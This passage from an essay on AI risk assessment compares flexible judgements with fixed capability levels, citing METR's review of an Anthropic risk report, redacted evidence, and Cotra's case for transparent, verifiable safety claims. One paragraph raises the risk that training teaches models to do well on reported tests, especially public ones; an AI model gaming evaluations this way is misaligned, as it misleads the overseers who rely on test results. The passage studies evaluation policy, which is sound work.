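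Flexible assessments leave much more room for disagreement. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic acknowledges that organisations may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

Outsiders often can't check such assessments. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers progress faster. This is a legitimate concern, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on most of the important points.

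Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can clearly verify or refute. A result on a fixed level is such a claim. But she also warns that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests that companies report, and public tasks would be especially vulnerable to this. An independent organisation could publish the rule and keep the tasks private, but outsiders would then have to trust it.

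Fixed levels are most useful when only a pass has automatic consequences. For example, a rule could require the developer to pay for an outside review if the model succeeds twice at level 4, without further discussion of whether the model is dangerous. After ten failures, the decision whether to release the model would still depend on the wider assessment, including how hard the testers had tried to get the model to succeed.
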